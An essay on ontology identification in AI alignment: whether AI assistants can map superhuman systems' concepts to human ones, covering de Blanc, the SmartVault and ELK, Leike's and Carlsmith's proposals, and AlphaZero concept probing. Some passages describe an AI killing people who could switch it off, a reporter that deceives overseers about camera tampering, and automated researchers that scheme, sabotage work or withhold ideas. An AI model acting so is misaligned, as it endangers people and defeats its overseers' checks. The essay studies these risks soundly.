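# Can Ontology Identification Be Left to AI-Assisted Alignment Research?

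## What is ontology identification, and what does deferring it mean?

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An ontology is the set of concepts and relations a person or AI system uses to model the world, such as debts and invoices for an accountant or molecules for a chemist. Modern AI systems learn their ontologies from data, without anyone writing them down, and these ontologies may not match ours. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of such a system's world model correspond to the things people mean and care about. Until someone does this, an instruction in human terms, such as "keep the diamond safe", doesn't refer to anything definite inside the system.

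Alignment researchers disagree about when anyone needs to solve ontology identification. Some argue that the mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours will matter only once AI systems are superhuman, and that by then AI assistants will be able to map one set of concepts to the other. Critics reply that people could not check this mapping, and that trusting the assistants that produced it assumes the problem is already solved.

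### Goals that lose their meaning

De Blanc (2011) gave an early formal treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world as the agent's model describes it. Suppose the model is classical physics and the goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. In that model, temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then replaces the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can now predict better, but it can no longer rank the outcomes it predicts. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

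One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A sensor reading or reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new ontology, O₁, back into the old one, O₀. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, and the agent scores a new state by averaging the old utilities under that distribution. To choose φ, he pairs it with a second map from O₀ to O₁ and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent converts a new state into old terms, predicts the result of an action there and converts the result back, the answer should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models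 should also predict the same sensor readings. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement.

He tried this on a toy corridor. The agent's old model has four squares in a row, and the agent can step left or right. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends, and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right end still gets utility 1, and every other square gets 0.

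That success depends a good deal on the choice of goal. The sensors single out the right end in both models, so φ is unlikely to mistranslate it. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the old model's four squares, the same φ would give utility 1 to the fourth of the new model's five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is not obvious that this is right, or what would make it right. Converting the middle square into the old model and back also returns the same square only about 28% of the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it does not scale to large ontologies. It also needs both models laid out as explicit tables of probabilities, and neural networks do not come in that form.

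Another standard example is the diamond maximizer, from the entry *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because its amount is easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This avoids the usual arguments about human values.

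Two difficulties still remain. The entry calls the first *unknown substrate*, meaning that the programmers may not know what the world ultimately consists of. A carbon nucleus has six protons and a proton consists of quarks, but something more fundamental may underlie quarks. The second is *unknown representation*. The programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still not know where to find it in the agent's model. If that model is an arbitrary program that predicts a camera feed well, they can interpret its output, which is a forecast of the feed, but they have no general rule for working out the quantity of diamond from the rest of the program.

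Suppose the programmers get round this by fixing the representation. The model records each atom's type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of its neighbours, and the utility function counts the 6s that have four 6s as neighbours. If the agent can only consider universes of classical atoms, evidence of nuclear physics will not lead it to reinterpret "carbon". Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. We would want it to reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Even a formula would leave some choices open, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons.

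A commenter on the entry objects that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, since nobody expects to hand-code a definition of diamond. A system that learns what "programmer" means from experience can keep using the same learning process after its model of physics changes, and update its beliefs about what the word refers to. This seems right about hand-written definitions, and it answers much of the worry about unknown substrate. It is weaker against unknown representation, because it assumes that learning from experience picks out the concept we intended. Whether the problem can be deferred also depends on when it will appear. According to the entry, that should be well before any revolution in science, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to *represent* diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

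### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether learning picks out the intended concept. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. People cannot operate the actuators themselves, so they train an AI system to do it. The system relies on a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

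Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. The predictor forecasts that footage correctly, which it could hardly do unless its internal state reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, an extra output of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

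To make the case exact, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable depends probabilistically on some of the others. The people have a Bayes net too, with different variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A short program can translate from the predictor's variables to the human's. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers that position, and sets the human variable to that value.

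The program is short partly because the example makes the task easy. One of the predictor's values already means "diamond", and someone already knows which coordinates count as the vault. (The robber's pack is harder because it moves, so the program would also have to find it.) For the general case, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what such functions should do, or even why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to the same reality, and that a correct translation goes from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables.

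A reporter that applies these functions is a *direct translator*. It reports in human terms what the predictor's own state implies. A *human simulator* instead takes only the actions and the footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that. The two compare as follows when someone asks where the diamond is.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
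|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
| A robber takes it in plain view | The theft | In the robber's pack | In the robber's pack |
| A robber takes it after rigging the camera | The diamond | In the robber's pack | In the vault |

People can supply reliable answers only where they can tell what happened, so a careful training set contains cases like the top two rows and none like the bottom one. Both reporters give the same answers on such a set, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the data favours neither. Adding cases like the bottom row makes matters worse if the people labelling them are fooled, because they will write "in the vault" and training will reward the human simulator for copying their mistake. The two reporters' answers differ only where human judgement fails, which is where the reporter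 was supposed to help. If training does produce the human simulator, the SmartVault's search will again favour any plan that tampers with the camera well enough to fool people.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator. Training often favours simpler solutions, and which of the two is simpler may depend on the size of the predictor. The direct translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a recipe for each human concept, whereas the human simulator needs the human's whole model and a way of reasoning in it. But the human's model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the recipes may get longer as more layers separate the predictor's variables from ours. Past some point, the human simulator may therefore become simpler. ARC looks for any plausible case in which a method fails, so this argument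 shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues also argue that, in the worst case, giving honest AI help to the people who label the data would not remove the ambiguity.

### How far apart two ontologies can be

The report describes eliciting latent knowledge as the general problem of getting a trained model to report what its internal state implies. Ontology identification is the special case in which the model reasons probabilistically, its model of the world corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They also considered only clear-cut questions, such as whether the diamond has been stolen if someone swaps it for a fake, and set aside puzzles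 such as whether it has been stolen if its atoms are replaced one at a time over many years. Their version is therefore narrower than the one in the diamond maximizer literature, where borderline cases such as carbon-14 are part of the problem.

They describe three kinds of mismatch. An AI system may use *lower-level* concepts than people do, for instance by modelling atoms where we think of solid objects and fluids. They consider this case useful for illustration but unlikely to occur, and think translation would probably be easier here than in the other cases. The best-known illustration of the problem, the example with (x, y, z) positions, is of this kind, although it is the kind that worried them least. Or the system may use *higher-level* concepts that people lack. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs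 or preferences. Such a system would have no variable for whether a particular person is content, but it could still predict what that person would say, which is all a human simulator needs.

They worried most about *messy* mismatch, where the system's internal workings do not sort into higher or lower levels, or even into concepts a person would recognise. Examples are hard to give, almost by definition, but the ones they suggest are rules of thumb about how to think that are interwoven with beliefs about the world, and a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. They had little evidence that this happens. In 2021, people who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but not much of the rest. The rest might have been alien concepts, or familiar ones that nobody had yet found.

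The optimistic alternative is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It holds that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters to distant parts of the world. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of learners, both human and artificial, will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth presented this as mainly an empirical claim, which nobody yet had the tools to test. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since proved, in *Natural Latents*, that certain conditions guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts. If the hypothesis is true of the things people care about, a correct translation exists and is fairly simple, but someone would still have to make sure that training finds it.

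### Leaving the problem for later

An alignment assistant is an AI system that does or supports alignment research, and such systems already exist for some kinds of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten familiar faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150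 scored attempts. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can measure them. They give eliciting latent knowledge as a contrasting example of a task that is hard to supervise.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes in more detail how automated alignment research might develop. At an early stage, agents improve scores on given measures, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the research directions and judge what the evidence shows overall. Later, agents invent their own research paradigms and measures and increasingly write the overall safety assessments, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Mapping the concepts of a superhuman system would probably belong to the later stage, because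 researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as a correct map.

Deferring ontology identification means leaving it for later, with AI systems doing most of the work. What researchers do today can vary widely under this plan. One option is to do nothing and let ordinary commercial progress supply the assistants, which then start from whatever literature happens to exist. This option takes the least effort but assumes the most. It assumes that no mismatch does serious harm before capable assistants arrive, and that the assistants turn out to be good at this kind of work even though nobody aimed for that.

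A more cautious researcher would do preparatory work now and leave the solution to the assistants. One candidate for this work is Arbital's toy problem, in which an agent learns a simple causal model of its surroundings. A program must then locate the objects of the agent's goal in that model, and locate them again after new information changes the model. Another candidate is to state what makes a translation correct, which ARC could not do in its report. An assistant could use results like these as a target and a means of scoring its attempts. They would also be worth having without an assistant, so in practice this policy can be hard to distinguish from working on the problem early.

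The remaining option is to build the assistants, which could easily use up a whole research budget. The builders would then do no direct work on ontology identification, but they would still have to decide what would justify relying on an assistant's answer to it.

An argument against one of these policies may not apply equally to the others. Evidence that today's systems already use concepts people lack would count heavily against doing nothing but hardly at all against building assistants. If people could not check an assistant's translations, that would weaken the case for both doing nothing and building assistants. It would, if anything, strengthen the case for preparatory work, since part of that work is to find out how people could check them.

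Safety researchers mean something slightly different by "deferring to AIs". Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses the phrase to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and would be in trouble if the systems proved badly misaligned. Partial deference limits the trust to certain tasks or keeps some weaker form of control. A laboratory could leave ontology identification to assistants and still check every mapping they proposed, if checking is possible, and this would involve little deference in Redwood Research's sense. A laboratory that deferred fully to AI systems before solving ontology identification would be handing over that problem too.

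## Why might the problem be left to AI assistants?

The case for deferral is spread over essays, interviews and forum discussions, and most people who defend one part of it do not defend the rest. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Present AI systems use concepts close to ours.
2. Serious divergence will come only with superhuman ability.
3. By then, AI assistants will be able to help people map the new concepts.
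4. The assistants' labour will be plentiful, whereas human alignment researchers are few.
5. Anyone who works on the mapping now must guess at ontologies that nobody has seen.

If all five are true, researchers should probably leave ontology identification alone for now and work on something else.

The claim about present systems is the easiest to test, because researchers can already look inside those systems. The claim about superhuman ability is also empirical but mostly a forecast, and the best evidence so far comes from systems that outperform people in narrow fields. The claim that assistants can help is only partly empirical. Measuring how well an AI system explains another system's concepts requires a standard for a good explanation, and researchers have not agreed on one. The supply of labour depends on the price of computing and on what laboratories choose to use it for. The claim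 about guessing depends on whether a method developed on weaker systems also works on stronger ones, which people could begin to test today.

### Concepts that lag behind ours

The forum post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* comes close to asserting the first two premises together. It coins *mesatranslation* for translation between human concepts and those of a system that understands the world less well than people do, and *metatranslation* for the case where the system understands it better. The post was written when the natural examples were the language model T5 and CLIP, a network that encodes images and text. Its author thought that every translation problem between people and the deep learning models of that time was mesatranslation.

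The distinction starts from a familiar story in which people tell an AI system to make them happy and it implants electrodes in their brains. The system may know that they meant something else, but this knowledge doesn't help if its goal is a cruder model of what people want, because it will look for the easiest way to satisfy that model. On this view, the problem is the goal's subhuman ontology, and a richer goal should help.

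"Can Ontology Identification Be Left to AI-Assisted Alignment Research?" tests this idea on the diamond maximizer. When Arbital described that agent, nobody had a good way to encode a concept like diamond. CLIP could later search five billion items by conceptual as well as visual similarity. Suppose the agent's goal is a version of T5 trained on many descriptions of matter being turned into diamond. The agent might feed itself the rewarding scenarios or, if it plans further ahead, might first kill everyone who could switch it off. If it cares about the outside world, it might still make whatever is easiest to make that resembles diamond, since the encoder captures what diamonds are similar to but little about what they are made of.

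Despite these failures, the author expects capabilities research to solve most mesatranslation problems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, to solve the rest. The reasoning seems to be that each failure reflects a worse understanding of the world than people have, which developers want to fix anyway. The author thinks metatranslation is harder and may be impossible. A superhuman system's concepts may differ from ours more in the way ours differ from a rat's than in the way human concepts differ between two centuries. Rats have a brain region that registers whether an object is familiar, but it is far from clear how to translate a rat's view of the world into ours.

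The rat example is also a problem for the first premise. A rat understands much less than a person, yet its concepts are still hard to translate. So even if today's systems lag behind us, their concepts could still be far from ours, though a mismatch in a less capable system may do less damage. There is more reason to think language models' concepts are close to ours, because the models learn from human writing, but that reason does not apply to a system that learns chess or protein structure without human writing.

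One commenter doubted that models were strictly worse than people even then, and thought the models were probably right at the threshold of metatranslation. The post also treats ability as a single level that a system is either below or above. If a system can be superhuman at one thing and mediocre at another, metatranslation could arrive one field at a time.

There is more agreement that superintelligence would make the problem worse. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer thinks we have a decent sense of what success would look like for today's systems, but he argues that if AI becomes superintelligent, people will find it difficult even to instruct it sensibly, apart from whether it would want to obey. This supports the second premise but does not by itself favour deferral, because someone could accept it and conclude that people should start early.

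### Assistants that can do philosophy

The proposal to leave the ontology problem to AI assistants came up in an online discussion of an essay on why alignment may be difficult. The essay treats ontology as one obstacle because an AI system would use different concepts from ours, partly because its mind works differently and partly because some human concepts are poor guides to prediction. Training on human data might bring its concepts closer to ours. A related obstacle is *indexicality*, the fact that many goals refer to the person who has them. For example, Alice wants good food in her own stomach. If Bob adopts her goal, he has to feed Alice, not himself, so someone must convert the goal from her point of view to his. According to the essay, a general method for this would resemble the theory of relativity, with meanings in place of positions and velocities, and nobody has worked it out.

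A commenter suggested building tool-like assistants that are competent at philosophy and having them help with both obstacles. Developers might not even need to train for this competence specifically, since language models may learn philosophical reasoning from their training data. But the commenter had two serious reservations. Relying on automated philosophical reasoning seemed risky before anyone understands what philosophy and reasoning are (a problem known as *metaphilosophy*), and there was some reason to think that this kind of reasoning would be especially hard for machine learning. Still, the commenter put the chance that we just get lucky at more than 10%. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and metaphilosophy, discusses the same worry in an interview with Forethought about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems on crucial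 questions.

The essay's author replied that AI tools would probably help much as enhancing human cognition would. Because their training data comes from humans, they would be better at work that needs faster thought or fewer random errors than at work that needs something like a bigger brain. The author also thought that assistants would succeed more often if someone had an idea of what problem they were solving. Much of the activity in philosophy departments is more easily explained by the wish to build connections or get funding, so the philosophical record is a doubtful guide to what solving a problem looks like.

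This exchange gives the third premise only modest support. A chance of more than 10% makes a plan worth trying but is far too low to rely on. The distinction between faster thought and a bigger brain also matters, because faster thought is suited to checking thousands of proposed translations for inconsistencies, but grasping a concept that no human has, well enough to explain it, sounds more like it takes a bigger brain.

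A more hopeful participant in a different discussion expects that aligned AI will probably be an obedient assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on, and that it will be very good at working out the implications of different views. Such an assistant could explain what follows from each way of extending a concept like diamond or theft to unfamiliar cases, and leave the choice to people. To do this, it would already need to understand the concept.

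### Leike's minimal viable product

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the most influential proposal for automating alignment research. It covers alignment as a whole and does not single out ontology identification. Leike borrows the idea of a minimal viable product (MVP), a first version that is just good enough to be useful. Here, the product is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

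Leike observes that humanity can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, which may not include finding a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. Building an MVP is a smaller task, and success would put more problems within reach. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. People could then pick the best of 100 or of 1,000,000 proposals. The premise about plentiful labour is clearest in Leike's claim that, since talent was the main bottleneck in alignment research, a laboratory could turn money into progress by buying computing power.

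The plan relies on people being able to tell which proposals are good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike says that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Critics object that selecting research for how good it looks will also select for research that fools the reviewer. Leike replies that the same difficulty applies to human work, since people who cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help will also struggle to recognise and adopt one that a human wrote.

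Leike's proposal requires only that the assistant sometimes say something helpful, not that it report everything it knows about a topic. Its builders could therefore use it for ontology identification without first solving ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge for the assistant itself. They would, however, need a way to tell which of its contributions are helpful. If it proposes forty mappings between a stronger system's concepts and ours, and only one is right, the other thirty-nine are harmless only if people can reject them.

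Leike admits that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a system that can do it may be close to one that speeds up AI progress in general. But he thinks automation of machine learning research is very likely to come anyway. In a discussion of OpenAI's approach, one of its defenders conceded that AI would help less with philosophy, where a charismatic manifesto can be persuasive and hard to refute. The defender doubted, however, that avoiding the worst misalignment would require solving many new philosophical problems. If ontology identification is one of these philosophical problems, the concession applies to it directly.

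OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes how a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. That work would include ontology identification if superintelligent systems turned out to need it. The plan requires many capable assistants, but present systems need not share our concepts.

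### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith defends Leike's idea more carefully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, humans do all the research. In the second, they first build AI systems that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and these systems help with the remaining work. Carlsmith argues that building these assistants should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans can succeed by the first route, they can also succeed by the second. The second might work even if the first doesn't, because humans may be able to build the assistants but unable to finish the research alone.

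This argument is about what is feasible, not how people should divide their time before the assistants exist, so it is not a reason to do no alignment research now. Carlsmith also distinguishes having such assistants from a "hand-off", in which humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Short of a hand-off, people could keep supervising the work and step in when they see a problem.

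Carlsmith's main worry is evaluation, which he thinks varies greatly by type of research. Some work has a numerical score, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Other work resembles normal science, where experiments and mathematics constrain what people can believe even though no single number settles a question. Conceptual research has neither kind of check, so people have to judge it by thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy and futurism, where he considers humanity's record much weaker.

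He therefore proposes that laboratories first automate the alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, then put a huge amount of that automated labour into finding better ways to evaluate everything else. Researchers could evaluate the output itself, for example by having AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. They could also evaluate the process that produced the output. For instance, they might train a system only on easy physics problems and then test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The result would give some evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for them to mark. They could also look inside the system for signs of deception. Once these methods are good enough, conceptual research should become safer to automate as well.

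Ontology identification spans several of Carlsmith's types of research. De Blanc's program minimised a numerical score, and an assistant could surely do that better than he did. Testing whether a certain part of a network represents diamonds is normal science, because researchers can alter that part and see whether the network's predictions about diamonds change as expected. But someone also has to explain why a low score or a successful experiment makes a translation correct, and that looks conceptual. Testing the reporter on questions whose answers people can judge would not distinguish ARC's direct translator from its human simulator, but experiments on the reporter's internal workings might. If so, much of the problem could become the kind of research that Carlsmith wants to automate first.

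Carlsmith thinks we have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but that failure is quite plausible. The AI researchers might be *scheming*, meaning working against their developers in pursuit of power, and might sabotage the work or withhold their best ideas. Even honest and capable ones might do poorly because alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from. A laboratory might also give excellent assistants too little time or computing power, since other projects would compete for the same machines. The premise that labour will be plentiful therefore depends on a decision that someone has yet to make about how to use those machines.

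### Guessing at systems that do not exist

The premise that early work must guess at unseen ontologies has the least explicit support. Neither Leike's proposal nor Carlsmith's main argument depends on it. The closest support comes from a commenter on Leike's proposal, who gave about a 30% chance both that alignment work will have the most leverage once models can do alignment research and that people should prepare to make the most of that time instead of trying to make progress now.

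The premise still has some merit. Neither ARC, when it described messy mismatch, nor de Blanc, when he designed his method, had a superhuman system to examine. A researcher with such a system and a thousand AI assistants to probe it would know which kinds of mismatch actually occur.

But the premise can be overstated, because *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* ends with experiments that anyone could run without a superhuman system. In one, researchers train an agent in a game like Minecraft and then change the rules, so that the agent's concepts leave out things that are now possible. They train a second agent on the new rules, try to translate the first agent's goals into its concepts, and check whether the goals are preserved. They could also make one agent much more able than the other, to imitate the gap between rat and human. The experiments would test translation methods on a mismatch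 that the researchers control, though the results might not predict what happens with a superintelligence.

Early work could also help the assistants. Another commenter on Leike's proposal thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly, and that doing a lot of alignment research may be a good way to learn how to automate it. This fits Carlsmith's worry about the shortage of examples, since an assistant trained on a field with few successes has little to imitate.

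### Does safe AI need ontology identification?

Leaving the problem to AI assistants would be easier to justify if safe AI did not depend on solving it. One critic of alignment research has argued that ontology identification is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe AI, because people already have very safe machine learning models that work in highly abstract spaces. A researcher who had written in favour of ontology identification agreed, but replied that few things are necessary or sufficient for safe AGI and that a better test is whether a line of research is useful. The researcher added that the critic's argument would also count against every safety technique not yet in use. The researcher thought the language models of the time were safe because they could not do much, which is no reason to expect more powerful systems to be safe.

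The researcher's argument seems stronger, but both sides accept that people might build safe AI without ontology identification, for instance by keeping a system under tight control or training it to check with people before it takes any action with large effects. This slightly strengthens the case for deferral, because putting off one route to safety is less risky if there are others. Having other routes does not help someone who plans to use a superhuman system's own knowledge to detect tampering of the kind in the SmartVault, because that plan requires a translation.

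### The argument at its strongest

A defender of deferral can rely on weaker premises. Present systems can lack some of our concepts, as long as most of the mismatches cause limited harm or are ones developers will fix for commercial reasons. The assistants do not have to be superhuman either. One commenter on the mesatranslation post imagined an organisation of AI systems as able as human geniuses, running at 1,000 times human speed. If their concepts stayed close to ours, people could talk to them without first solving the harder translation problem, and each generation of assistants could study a successor only slightly more able than itself.

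Human researchers working today have neither that speed nor the system they hope to translate. They also have no agreed way to recognise a correct translation, so Leike's point about human proposals applies to theirs. Carlsmith notes that we often have good evidence that human colleagues are trying to do honest work, and comparable evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. A defender can accept this and argue that researchers should therefore work now on getting that evidence and on methods for checking assistants' work. Such methods would also be useful for many other problems.

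In this form, the argument is that a researcher will do more towards solving ontology identification by spending the next year on assistants whose work people can check than by working on the problem directly, provided that those assistants arrive before a mismatch does serious harm. This could be true even if the problem is hard and important, and even if some work on it now would succeed.

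## Do superhuman systems think in concepts people lack?

The premise that an AI's concepts diverge seriously from ours only once it has superhuman ability is easiest to test in narrow fields, where researchers can study the internals of a program that outperforms every human and compare its concepts with ours. They can also examine earlier, weaker versions from the same program's training to see whether the gap grew.

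Researchers can check whether a human concept is present in a network by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts a human label from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input). The probe is usually linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful probe might compute the label itself even if the network doesn't represent the concept. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to alter the activations to find out whether the network uses it.

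Probes for human concepts cannot reveal concepts that people lack, since nobody has labels for those. Researchers instead have to look for structure that affects the system's choices but that no known concept explains. If they find some, it matters whether people can learn it, because a concept that people can learn can be translated even if it is new.

### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. With this search, AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level. It never saw a human game, so it cannot have learned any human concepts by imitating people, as a language model might.

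McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for many human chess concepts in the network. Some, such as mobility, threats and king safety, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty for using many activations, and tested it on positions not used to train it. They did this at every layer of the network and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

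For concepts that take a range of values, the researchers measured success by r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, r² was very low early in training. It began to climb after about 16,000 training steps, and by 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 in the layers after the tenth. r² followed a similar path for many other concepts, and a second training run gave much the same results. As AlphaZero became a far better player over this period, its network also became easier to read in human terms.

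One exception was material imbalance, an assessment of which side has the better set of pieces. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes for it began to do worse in the later layers. Probes for threats and the difference in piece count showed a similar drop in well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these concepts for an intermediate step and then discard them, or may go on encoding them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Neither explanation requires concepts that people lack, but the drop is also roughly what we would see if the network were starting to diverge from human concepts, and the probes cannot rule that out.

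The researchers also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore captures in progress because its search will deal with them, while AlphaZero's network has to do some of the looking ahead itself. So even when a probe fits a concept well, the network's version can differ systematically from the human one.

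But the overall agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AlphaZero receives the board as a set of grids, one for each type of piece, so its designers gave it the basic concepts of chess. It also shares its goal with human players. A system that had to discover "diamond" from camera footage, for its own purposes, would start with neither advantage.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

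Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for what the human concepts leave out. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with inferior lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

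v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at matching points in a favoured and a rejected line. Among the directions that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which keeps the concept simple. The idea is that AlphaZero chose the favoured line because it contained more of something, and v points towards that something. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

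This produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and directions that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved more on a concept when they trained on its own positions than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

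A novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. It keeps a concept if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than activations from human games do. AlphaZero's games seem to contain more variety by this measure. In one late layer, activations from 17,184 positions in its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the same number of human positions. But both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter picks out concepts that arise more in the positions AlphaZero reaches than in those people reach. These are not necessarily concepts people lack.

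The more direct test was to teach the surviving concepts to people. Four grandmasters, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

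| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four improved, but the last player by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although it made that comparison for the student networks. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the final round. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

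In one example of these concepts, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The seemingly minor pawn advance weakens Black's king enough that, in one important line, White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for the concept and two of four afterwards.

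Teaching did not always work. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

It is debatable whether any of this is a new concept. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues deliberately count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They think AlphaZero differs from people largely in which concepts it treats as relevant, such as by putting less weight on material. If so, much of the difference is in emphasis, which seems easier to overcome than a lack of shared concepts.

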